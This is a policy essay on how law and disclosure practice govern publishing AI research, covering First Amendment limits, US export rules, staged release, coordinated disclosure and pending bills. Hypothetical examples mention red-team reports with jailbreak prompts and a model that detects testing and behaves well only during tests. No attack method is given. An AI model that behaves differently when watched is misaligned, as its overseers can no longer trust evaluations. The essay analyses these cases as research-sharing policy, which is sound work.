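Recipes and manuals are written for people, so they are easier to recognise as speech than source code is. The government accepted this in Bernstein's case when it contrasted source code with "blueprints, recipes, and 'how-to' manuals". A judge can still block instructions that are dangerous enough, as Warren did. The government can also punish people for some instructions after publication. Federal law makes it a crime to distribute information about making a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that someone use it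 in a violent crime, but a researcher who publishes a warning has no such intent.

Mark and Scher suggest that the government could rely on more speculative harms when it defends limits on model releases. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government ban training for designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof of an imminent attack. But the case concerned people working directly with named groups, and the Court left them free to speak independently. It therefore supports a ban on coaching a hostile laboratory much better than a ban on publishing research to the general public.

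They also suggest that company research may get less protection than academic work. This seems doubtful for papers because, although courts give less protection to advertising, a scientific paper does not become an advertisement just because a company's employees wrote it.

Their point about Congress is stronger, but officials may not wait for a new law, as the June 2026 letter to Anthropic showed. Cremean expects courts to uphold export agencies' decisions.

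### Banning, funding and agreeing

The government has more freedom to restrict research it pays for. It can refuse to fund dangerous work, as the 2026 biology policy does, or offer contracts that limit publication. However, in a 2013 case about grants for fighting AIDS, the Supreme Court held that an agency may decide what its money pays for but may not use a grant to control what the recipient says outside the funded programme.

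Conditions on the funded work itself can also be unlawful. In 1991 a federal judge struck down a contract clause that let the government stop Stanford from publishing preliminary results of research on an artificial heart. A narrow condition agreed in advance, such as a requirement to leave working attack code out of a report, would be easier to defend than a general right to block anything sensitive.

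The First Amendment limits the government, so it does not stop laboratories from keeping findings secret or researchers from agreeing not to publish. Mark and Scher describe how the physicist Leo Szilard and others withheld nuclear results before the United States entered the Second World War. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong, turned to heavy water instead, and never obtained enough of it. Voluntary secrecy may therefore have slowed the German programme.

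An agreement with the government can also restrict what people publish. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review. But the court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use threats to make private parties suppress speech. If a company agreed to withhold a paper after BIS hinted that it would otherwise face export controls, the company could argue that its agreement was not voluntary. Kessler's remark to Congress about the "tools at our disposal" would support that argument.

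### Three papers

The government almost certainly could not lawfully ban a university group's paper on a new interpretability method. Someone could use the method to design a better model, as happened with H3, but any resulting harm would be neither direct nor immediate. The accompanying source code is also a way for researchers to exchange ideas. A funding agency could ask to see a draft, but it would need a much stronger reason to block publication.

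A red-team report with working material is harder because it contains several kinds of information, and a judge could treat them separately, as Warren did with Morland's article:

- The description of the weakness and the success rates are ordinary scientific speech.
- A program that attacks models automatically is mostly functional, so the government could restrict its distribution more easily.
- Jailbreak prompts are plain English that also directs a machine. The Ninth Circuit panel foresaw something like this in 1999, when it warned that computers' ability to obey spoken commands should not give officials unlimited power over speech. That favours protecting the prompts, although the opinion does not bind anyone.
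- A model's tested, complete method for making a dangerous virus would give the government its strongest case. It would still have to prove that the method works and that readers could not easily find it elsewhere.

The government could reasonably make funding conditional on removing the virus method, and the researchers could agree to leave it out even without that condition.

The training paper gives a full recipe for halving the cost of training. Its text, equations and source code are all expression. The government could argue, as it did about the hydrogen bomb, that the recipe would help a rival country avoid dead ends. But Judge Warren accepted that argument about a weapon, under a law that specifically covered the information. This recipe would help hospitals as well as hostile armies, and it would do no damage until someone obtained chips, trained a model and misused it. Even if Congress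 passed a classification law, a judge would probably want much stronger evidence before blocking the paper, though weights released with it would be easier to restrict.

If a company paid for the work, the government could not limit publication through grant conditions, though the company could still keep the methods secret.

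## How could researchers share findings differently?

The Constitution makes it hard for the government to block a research paper, but researchers can choose to publish less, publish later or tell only certain people. Proposals for doing so differ in what researchers share, with whom and when, who decides, and the drawbacks of the restriction.

Suppose a team at an American university, with one member in London, finds a signal inside a language model that shows when the model has stopped learning from a type of text during training. Safety researchers could use the signal to notice when a model picks up an unwanted behavior. Developers could use it to skip useless text and train the same model for 30% less money. The team has an explanation of the signal, measurements that show it is real, and a recipe, with code, for cheaper training. Its funders have set no conditions, so the team is free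 to publish all three.

### Staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a small version, citing "concerns about malicious applications". OpenAI alone decided what to release and when. It released larger versions in May and August and gave a few outside research groups early access to the full model. It released the full model publicly in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

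Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, report that some researchers supported the decision, while many prominent ones openly criticised it. One critic, Zachary Lipton, suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype. Whittlestone and Ovadya thought that people disagreed about how dangerous openness and secrecy were, whether holding back works when another group may release the same thing, and how soon much more dangerous systems would arrive. If such systems were coming soon, it made sense to practise on a fairly harmless one. Later events support that argument. Few people worry about GPT-2 now, but seven years later Anthropic was limiting access to Mythos 5.

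Staged release assumes that the last stage will eventually be safe. Mills (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that some staff at the two companies doubt their strongest models will eventually be safe to release.

Staged release also works better for models than for ideas. A developer can release a small model before a large one, but the team can't release a smaller version of its insight. If the team posted the explanation and measurements now and the code in six months, a good engineer could write the code in the meantime. The delay would mostly inconvenience people who wanted to check the result.

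### The disclosure ladder

A more detailed scheme comes from Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, who wants researchers to be open about their evidence even when they keep a capability private. Drug companies do something similar when they publish trial protocols and side effects but not how to make the drug. The scheme has four levels:

| Level | What researchers release | What the team would do |
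|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data, test procedures and overall results | Publish everything, including the recipe |
| L1: public with redactions | The same, minus sensitive prompts, weights or attack details | Publish the explanation and measurements without the recipe |
| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who accept conditions | Send the recipe to three laboratories that will try to reproduce the result |
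| L3: delayed release | A notice now, and the material once the risk has fallen | Announce that the recipe exists and publish it later |

A committee decides on each restriction. It includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who did not work on the study and at least one outside expert. They must record who could misuse the material and in what way, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether redaction or limited access would reduce it, which level they chose, and when they will reconsider. A public log names the members and the kinds of material withheld. Outsiders can challenge the decision, which then goes to a new committee. At least half of the new committee's members must have taken no part in the first.

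This would take a lot of time, so Navaie reserves the full set of duties for claims used to justify deploying a model or making policy. Navaie has tested the code's scoring system on eight published papers, and raters mostly agreed, but the test did not cover the committees.

Researchers can share evidence without sharing the capability more easily for a jailbreak than for the training signal. To convince anyone that the signal saves 30%, the team has to show when it appears and what happens if a developer skips text at that point, which is most of what someone would need to use the method.

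### Coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure adapts responsible disclosure, a practice for reporting software flaws, to dangerous AI capabilities. Whoever finds such a capability reports it to a government coordinator, who tells the agencies and companies that can prepare defences, and the public hears later. For example, if a developer found that an unreleased model was unusually good at breaking into power-grid software, the developer and the government could use it to find and fix the software's weaknesses before the model is released.

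The largest AI companies already have a private channel for sharing some findings. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement in March 2025 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. It is unclear how binding the agreement is, and it does not appear to cover methods for making models safer.

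Coordinated disclosure needs a clear definition of a dangerous capability. Without one, cautious companies may send the coordinator too many reports while others send too few. The training signal would probably fall outside a narrow definition, since it does not directly help anyone build a weapon or break into a computer. A defender also could not do much about it. Officials might still want to know, because rules based on computing power become weaker when training needs less of it.

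Companies also have to trust the government with the information. The officials who receive a report may be able to restrict the model, as Commerce did with Fable 5.

### A closed network

Nate Soares argued in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) that researchers should keep interpretability work private if it could significantly advance capabilities. He would support a network across organisations whose members share freely with one another and commit not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. Members would presumably decide whom to admit. One commenter suggested confidentiality agreements, a central list of trusted people and a forum off the public internet.

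Soares did not think the field was close to such insights yet, and he accepted that secrecy would slow research and make it harder for the field to grow. He also thought making open capabilities research private was much more important. His proposal is therefore meant for unusual findings. The training signal might be one, in which case the team would tell only the network about it.

Some commenters thought he underestimated the drawbacks. Interpretability partly involves building software, which improves because thousands of people use it, report problems and fix them. One commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could look inside their own models fairly easily. This is a good argument for publishing tools but a weaker one for publishing the recipe, because a developer could use the recipe without thousands of people improving it first.

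Another commenter feared that if worried researchers hold back, the people who worry least will build the most advanced systems. The network would also struggle to enforce its members' promises, because someone who leaves for a company that trains large models will still know what they learned.

### Review before publication

Laboratories, conferences and funders can review research before it becomes public. Leading laboratories have described their policies mainly in terms of safety. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, while sharing safety research would become more important. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did not publish capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress. Google said in a 2019 statement, quoted by Whittlestone and Ovadya, that it generally shares research but first reviews the risk of abuse. It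 considers the scale of the benefits and harms, how unusual the work is, and what could reduce the risk.

Staff also describe commercial motives. In April 2025, the Financial Times cited seven current and former scientists in reporting that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *On closed-door AI safety research* adds that the new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers said the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad.

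The same essay includes conflicting accounts of how much safety research OpenAI publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of it goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said it publishes most of its work on extreme risks. Both could be right, since French-Owen was writing mainly about practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm. But Steven Adler, another former employee, remembered pushback against papers that drew attention to extreme risks. A lead researcher at Anthropic said staff there are "generally very free to publish" but weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

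These accounts are at least a year old, and outsiders can't easily check them. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* sorted 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 DeepMind papers by topic, but counting publications can't show what a company held back. If the team worked at one of these companies, the company's reviewers would have a commercial reason to withhold a recipe that saves 30% of training costs. They might also believe that withholding it was safer, and outsiders couldn't tell which reason led to the decision.

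Conference review is more open but usually narrower. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reproduces a conference checklist that includes a question about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors can answer that the question does not apply. The team could truthfully say so because it is releasing neither a dangerous dataset nor a model, even though its paper describes the whole method. Researchers also often post papers online before a conference reviews them.

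Funders could step in earlier. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest assessing risks at the start of a project, as ethics boards do in medicine, though they admit this is hard for research into very general capabilities. A funder reading the team's proposal would have seen only a plan to study how models learn.

### Technology control plans

Colleagues see a finding long before the public does. Khawam and Schnabel recommend a technology control plan for every frontier laboratory whose foreign staff might see controlled information (*Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Just Security, July 2026). Such a plan sets out in writing who inside an organisation may use controlled technology, and under what conditions.

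BIS expects such a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. Khawam and Schnabel would adapt the information security part for AI by having laboratories log what staff ask a model and what it answers. Other industries record who opened which file, but a model can produce controlled information on demand.

They would match the screening to the harm that a person's access could cause:

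- **Most staff** need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists.
- **People who query unreleased models or run weapons and hacking tests** need a review of their contacts with certain countries, such as regular travel or business ties.
- **The few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards** need the most rigorous checks, which could continue throughout their employment.

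The company decides who gets access, but BIS still has to approve any licence, and each application covers one person. The State Department has a policy of denying ITAR licences for Chinese nationals, so Khawam and Schnabel expect laboratories to keep those employees away from some weapons tests.

Screening can also conflict with privacy law. In California, an employer that orders an outside background report must explain the inquiry to the employee, get written consent and offer a copy, which could alert a spy to the investigation. Clumsy screening could also drive people away, and about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated.

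A company could use a control plan to limit the training recipe to the people who need it. Those people could include foreign staff, because AI training methods are not generally on BIS's list. The company would still have to decide whether to publish the recipe.

### Who gains from restricted sharing?

Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that less openness could give a few wealthy research groups and countries too much control over AI. Large laboratories are the most likely members of a closed network and can most easily afford reviewers and background checks. They may also benefit from secrecy. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that a company might want to be known as the only safe one, or might hide an expensive safety technique so that nobody asks why the company isn't using it. The essay cites interviews in the self-driving car industry, where staff treated safety knowledge as a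 competitive advantage. AI companies have similar incentives but may not behave the same way.

Whittlestone and Ovadya reply that established procedures could stop laboratories from using the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. Navaie's public log and named reviewers might do this, but a company's own safety staff can take the outside expert's place on the committee if the relevant knowledge is proprietary. Navaie requires an outsider only for claims that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures, and for claims that justify deployment or policy decisions. A paper on the training signal might make neither kind of claim, so a company could restrict it without consulting anyone outside.

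Restricted sharing can also weaken independent checking. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites Charnock and colleagues' argument that limited access makes outside evaluators miss more real problems and erodes trust in their results. Navaie proposes giving vetted outsiders the sensitive material, but that helps only if they can report what they find. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, because the companies feared for their trade secrets.

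Publishing a finding openly does not guarantee that others will check it. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team test of its main claim. Ten papers are too few for a precise estimate, and only one met Navaie's standard for transparency, so the sample provides little evidence about what happens when researchers release everything.

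Withholding material is not a sign of care. Happe and Cito found concrete protective steps in four of the 27 papers on hacking agents that released code or prompts, and in four of the 27 that released neither. A team that restricts access to its material therefore needs to do more to show care, such as letting outsiders test the material and publish their conclusions.

### Which schemes keep the exclusion?

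The team begins with the fundamental research exclusion, but some of the schemes would remove it from the recipe:

| Scheme | Exclusion for the recipe | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Kept if the team intends to publish every stage | Record the plan and a date |
| Ladder, redactions (L1) | Lost if the team decides to keep the recipe back | Redact as little as possible |
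| Ladder, controlled access (L2) | Lost if recipients must keep the recipe secret | Share a draft meant for publication instead |
| Ladder, delayed release (L3) | Kept with a firm plan, but doubtful if the risk may never fall | Set a date and keep the final say |
| Coordinated disclosure | Kept if the team stays free to publish afterwards | Agree on a deadline, not a veto |
| Closed network | Lost | Check each foreign recipient first |
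| Company review | Absent until the company clears the recipe | Clear safety findings early |
| Conference review | Kept | Submit only what the team means to publish |
| Private funder with a veto | Lost until the veto ends | Offer the funder an advisory review |
| Technology control plan | Usually unaffected | Restrict controlled inputs, not the whole project |

The reviews that BIS expressly accepts do not include review by a private committee that can forbid publication on safety grounds. If Navaie's committee only advises, the researchers are still free to publish, but if its decisions bind them, the recipe is probably subject to the EAR until the committee approves publication.

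Outside evaluators have a similar problem if the company they are evaluating can suppress their findings.

Instead of using controlled access, the team could send the full draft, including the recipe, to academic groups in London and elsewhere and ask them to try to reproduce the result. Under eCFR's *Published*, the rule for manuscripts submitted to journals also covers drafts sent to other people doing fundamental research, if the authors intend to publish them. Asking the groups not to circulate the draft is probably safer than having them sign a secrecy agreement, which would look more like a restriction on publication.

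The team's employer may be stricter than BIS. Berkeley Lab tells its staff that they lose the exclusion if they let a sponsor approve publications or accept limits on team members' citizenship. A university with such a policy could put the exclusion at risk by barring foreign researchers from a whole project to protect a single borrowed model or dataset.

If the team decides never to publish the recipe, none of these steps will keep it within the exclusion. The team can still publish the explanation and measurements, and at present it could probably send the recipe to its member in London without a licence.

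## How could the law be changed?

Congress, BIS or an international treaty could change the export rules. Most of the bills that would narrow open research would limit whom federally funded researchers can work with and leave the fundamental research exclusion (section 734.8) unchanged. Most of the changes that would help a cautious safety team share its findings have no sponsor.

The bills will lapse if the present Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, expect Democrats to take control of Congress that month, so Republican sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills while in the minority.

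Two hypothetical papers, both from federally funded American universities, make the proposals easier to compare. The safety paper explains how a model detects that it is being tested, and one of its authors works at Beihang University, a Beijing institution on the Entity List. The capabilities paper gives a complete method for halving the cost of training, and all its authors are American. Both teams are free to publish and intend to, so both papers are outside the EAR today.

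### Limits on whom researchers can work with

Senator Tom Cotton and three other Republicans introduced the *Protecting American Research and Talent Act* (2025) in September 2025. It would stop federal agencies from awarding a university grants or contracts specifically to do fundamental research with a "covered entity". The bill takes its definition of fundamental research from NSDD-189, which used it in 1985 to identify research that the government should leave unrestricted, and applies it to research that the government would refuse to fund. Oddly, the ban would not cover a proprietary project with the same partner, though other laws might.

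The covered entities include companies and universities on two Pentagon lists, and every university in the Chinese government's "Double First-Class" programme for leading institutions. They also include any foreign person with a degree from one of these universities. A Chinese citizen who graduated from Peking University fifteen years ago would count, even if she had worked in California ever since. An ordinary grant that paid her salary might be allowed, because its specific purpose would not be to collaborate with her. But the bill counts sponsoring a researcher's visa as collaboration, so a cautious university might not want to rely on that argument.

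An agency could waive the ban only for a university where fewer than 15% of students are international, and where students from China and other "countries of concern" make up less than 5% of that group. Neither limit depends on the subject of the research, and many leading research universities are far above the first.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, introduced a broader bill in May 2026. The *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), or SIRA Act, would bar everyone who works on a federal research award, including companies, from using the money to collaborate with an entity on any of fourteen named US government lists, or with an individual "associated with" one. The lists serve very different purposes. For example, one names Chinese military companies and another deals with forced labour.

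Collaboration under the proposed SIRA Act includes writing a paper together, exchanging results, sharing software and jointly supervising students. An agency could grant a waiver for national security, or for a collaboration essential to a clearly defined scientific or public health purpose. In *Proposed SIRA Act May Signal Expanded Restrictions on Foreign Research Collaborations* (2026), the law firm Choate expects universities to have to screen co-authors, visiting researchers and students.

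The safety team could not use its grant to work with the Beihang author without a waiver, but the capabilities team could post its recipe online, where anyone at Beihang could download it. If the Beihang author moved to the capabilities team, the bill would restrict that team instead, because the restrictions don't depend on what a paper helps people do.

The case for the SIRA Act is stronger than this comparison suggests, because the Corson panel worried most about the know-how that visitors pick up by working on a project, and the bill would cut off some of that contact. But the panel would have restricted participation only for technologies that met its four criteria, while the bill would apply to every field of research.

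Both bills work through funding and leave section 734.8 and NSDD-189 unchanged. A privately funded American team could therefore keep writing papers with Beihang, as BIS's advice on the Entity List allows.

### Is there evidence for these limits?

The House Select Committee on China's *How to Stop China’s Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026) summarises an October report in which Moolenaar made the case for the SIRA Act. The committee also released more than 700 pages of records from investigations at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which describe researchers who failed to disclose foreign appointments, payments from Chinese institutions or membership of Chinese talent programmes. These disclosure failures are serious, but they support closer checks on grant recipients, which the report also recommends, more than a ban on fully declared collaborations.

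Stoff (2025), the founder of a research-security organisation, gave the Senate the stronger argument that China often gains from American fundamental research without committing espionage or theft as criminal law defines them. Stoff called government talk of stolen academic secrets "misleading and misguided". If Stoff is right, much of the problem is lawful collaboration, which stricter enforcement of the existing law can't stop.

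*Fox in the Henhouse*, a report by the House Select Committee on China, argues that China doesn't return American openness, because the state directs Chinese research towards its military and economic goals. This is less convincing for AI than for a field like rocket engines, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published training methods that American researchers have used.

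Moolenaar's report also calls for agencies to suspend or debar universities that break the rules, without waiting for a criminal conviction, according to AIP's *The Week of Oct 19, 2026* (2026). The same month, Moolenaar asked the Pentagon to designate more than 100 additional Chinese institutions as security risks. If the Pentagon agreed and added them to a list that the SIRA Act covers, the ban would extend to them without another vote in Congress.

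Universities opposed an earlier Moolenaar bill, the SAFE Research Act. According to AIP, it would have made applicants for federal money disclose travel to certain countries and gifts from people there. The AAU, an association of leading research universities, asked Congress to drop the act from the annual defence bill. A letter on the website of the AAMC, which represents medical schools, called the act "problematically broad" and said it duplicated existing requirements. The SIRA Act could also be criticised as too broad, since it never defines "associated with".

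### Pressure on NSDD-189 without a new law

Agencies have moved to restrict foreign research ties without waiting for Congress. The Pentagon told 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal money, Peck (2026) reports in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*. More than 80 collaborations ended, according to the House Select Committee on China (2026). The committee also reports that the NSF has announced a similar policy, which would bar senior researchers from collaborating with listed entities on NSF-funded work.

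These policies are harder to reconcile with NSDD-189 than the bills are, because the directive allows such restrictions only where a statute provides for them. An act of Congress clearly qualifies, but an agency's own policy needs a statute that authorizes it, and it isn't obvious that the existing research-security laws authorize these policies. But universities may have trouble using this argument in court, because a presidential directive is mainly an instruction from the president to the executive branch.

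Congress also considered an amendment to the 2026 defence bill that, according to Mayer Brown, would have required universities to track researchers on some Pentagon-funded projects after they left and tell the Commerce Department about any later work with designated foreign entities. The amendment, which failed, applied to research "relating to" items under dual-use export controls. That phrase is loose and might have covered a fully publishable study of a controlled laser, even though the study itself would be outside the EAR.

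The White House's August *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) is more ambivalent. It promises to protect research from foreign "theft, diversion, and exploitation" but adds that these efforts must not unduly slow innovation, and it aims to attract and keep "top-tier global talent". Graham (2026), in *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*, contrasts this with the previous year's National Security Strategy, in which the administration complained that global talent "undercuts American workers". Amending section 734.8 would take a new regulation or a statute, so the science strategy, which only guides agencies, would not by itself affect either paper.

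### A treaty that would ban some research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would restrict research based on what it makes possible. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) before it is safe. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used to train models. Members would also prohibit research that advances progress towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify.

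The two parts of the treaty depend on each other, because more efficient training methods weaken any limit on computing power. The capabilities paper would therefore be an obvious target, and its authors' willingness to publish would count against them. The safety paper would probably be legal, and it would not matter under the treaty that one author works at Beihang.

No government has adopted the draft treaty. Inspectors could count chips and monitor data centres, but they would struggle to detect a training idea, which can be written in a notebook. Members would also have to decide which papers are dangerous before anyone knew what those papers would lead to. In the United States, Congress would need to pass a law to enforce the ban, and a treaty would not exempt that law from the First Amendment.

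### Making it easier to share safety findings

The opposite approach would protect researchers who withhold dangerous information from the public but want to share it with people who can help. For example, the safety team might leave unpublished the exact prompts that make a model behave well only during tests, and send them in confidence to Britain's AI Security Institute.

BIS could extend the exclusion to keep the prompts outside the EAR, or it could create a licence exception, which would leave them subject to the EAR but let the team send them without a licence. Extending the exclusion is safer for the team because BIS cannot use an is-informed letter on something outside the EAR. A licence exception might stop applying if BIS issued such a letter, unless BIS had written the exception to prevent that.

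Computer security offers a precedent. BIS controls some technology for "intrusion software", which gets round a computer's defences, but the main technology controls do not apply to vulnerability disclosure. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. Neither BIS nor any member of Congress appears to have formally proposed an equivalent exemption for AI models.

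An AI version could cover information about a model's weaknesses that a researcher sends to the developer, or to a safety institute approved by BIS, for testing or repair. Defining it by recipient and purpose would be better than exempting "safety research", which would tempt companies to relabel their training methods as safety work. The training recipe would then normally get no special treatment. Findings that both improve safety and make training cheaper would still be difficult cases.

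Biosecurity testing would need exceptions from two agencies. A BIS exception could let a foreign specialist see unpublished information about a controlled virus, but the State Department would have to write its own for anything under the ITAR. OpenAI has complained to the White House, but neither agency appears to have formally proposed an exception. In the meantime, the agencies could confirm that good-faith testing does not count as "supporting" a weapons programme and process applications for foreign testers faster.

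Guidance would be the easiest change because BIS can publish answers to questions without writing a new regulation. *Just Security* has pressed the export agencies to address controlled information in models' answers. BIS could also settle some questions about publication that nobody appears to have formally raised with it:

- Does a team lose the exclusion if an independent safety committee can forbid publication?
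- When a company publishes only a few of its training papers, is its training research still the kind that scientists ordinarily publish?
- If a foreign researcher gets controlled information from a model, is the exporter the developer or the organisation that runs it?

BIS could later change its answers, but researchers would at least know what it thinks.

An explicit exemption for academic AI research would probably achieve less. Both papers are already exempt, and an exemption limited to universities could leave out independent non-profit institutes, as the ITAR exemption does. No one appears to have formally proposed such an exemption under the EAR.

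### Adding AI methods to the control list

BIS could instead name the AI methods it considers dangerous. The quickest way is the 0Y521 series, a set of temporary entries for items not otherwise on the control list. BIS can add an item because it would give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or for foreign policy reasons. An entry lasts a year unless BIS extends it. In January 2020 BIS used the series to control a narrow kind of software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images.

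A 0Y521 entry has some advantages over the June 2026 letter to Anthropic: it is public, applies to every exporter, and expires. A permanent ECCN would give researchers even more certainty, and BIS could ask for comments on the definition first. BIS does not appear to have formally proposed either one for general training methods.

The definition would be difficult to write. BIS might try to control "technology that halves the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance", but it would have to specify which test measures performance. A method can also halve the computing power needed to train a small model and save none on a large one. The inventors may not know whether it works on large models until they have spent millions of dollars testing it, yet they would have to classify the method before showing it to a foreign colleague.

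Neither kind of entry would stop the capabilities team from publishing. Either kind would affect the recipe only if the team, or a company with the same idea, kept it private, and publishing would then be the simplest way to avoid needing a licence. BIS could close this gap by not applying the exemptions for published information and fundamental research to the entry, as it once did for encryption software. Officials would then be licensing scientific papers, which would raise constitutional problems.

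Congress is also considering controls on access to technology. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign users who reach controlled items over a network. The act wouldn't restrict either paper, but it could make the experiments harder for a foreign safety researcher to repeat if the experiments need controlled chips or if BIS adds models to its list. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a package of export-control bills, including one on the theft of AI models, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft*.

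### The frontier AI bills

Three other proposals in Congress concern the most capable AI models. Hashim and colleagues say all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The proposals mainly regulate models and developers, so they would probably not affect the text of either paper.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a research exemption, although its coverage does not depend on whether the work is research. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and reserves extra tiers for the developers that spend the most on AI. A typical university project would fall far below the threshold, but a university that did train such a model could count as a frontier developer, because the definition covers "any entity" operating in interstate or foreign commerce.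 The summary accompanied the July version of the bill. Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill without the formal support of its original Republican co-lead.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If the capabilities team used its recipe to build such a model, it might be able to publish the paper but not the model.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would go further by letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, limit how fast companies' models improve or restrict the "inputs" to their development. A better training method is arguably an input, so officials might stop a company from using one even if it had been published. Hashim and colleagues think the draft would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Such a ban could also stop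 automated safety research. Exempting safety work would be risky, because a system that can run interpretability experiments on its own may also be able to improve training methods. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

### Which changes would work?

The table shows where each proposal stood in early December 2026 and what it would mean for the two papers.

| Proposal | Status | Safety paper with a Beihang author | Capabilities paper by an American team |
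|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting American Research and Talent Act | Introduced September 2025 | No federal grant for the collaboration | No effect |
| SIRA Act | Introduced May 2026 | No federal money for the collaboration without a waiver | No effect |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | No government has adopted it | Probably legal | Probably illegal |
| Safety-sharing exception | Not formally proposed | Team could send withheld prompts to approved partners | No effect |
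| 0Y521 entry or new ECCN for training methods | Not formally proposed | No effect | No effect unless the team withholds the recipe |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House in January 2026 | Foreign testers might lose access | Foreign testers might lose access |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Two bills and a discussion draft | Little or no effect | Could restrict a powerful model built with the recipe |

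The SIRA Act would be fairly easy to enforce, at least at first, because authors list their employers and funders on their papers. Mayer Brown recounts how Moolenaar and Senator Chuck Grassley drew attention to 31 papers that a Stanford professor had written with a Chinese centre on the Entity List. All 31 acknowledged support from the Energy Department. But if a university could lose its grant because of the names on a paper, some collaborators would leave them off, and investigators would no longer have their best evidence.

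BIS would struggle to enforce a control on training methods because nobody can reliably tell how much a new method will help a competitor. Lawmakers may therefore prefer lists of institutions, since a university can check a co-author's employer in minutes.

Those lists harm individual researchers, who can't undo a degree from Peking University the way they can leave Beihang. The Protecting American Research and Talent Act would make such graduates a legal risk for American universities while the White House says it wants to attract foreign scientists. China could also benefit from these graduates' know-how if they went home.

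A narrow safety-sharing exception has neither problem. BIS would have to judge whether to trust the recipient, as it already does in ordinary licensing decisions. Foreign researchers at approved institutes would gain access instead of losing it. The exception would not keep the capabilities recipe from anyone, but it would stop penalising a team for sending a dangerous finding only to the people who can fix the problem.
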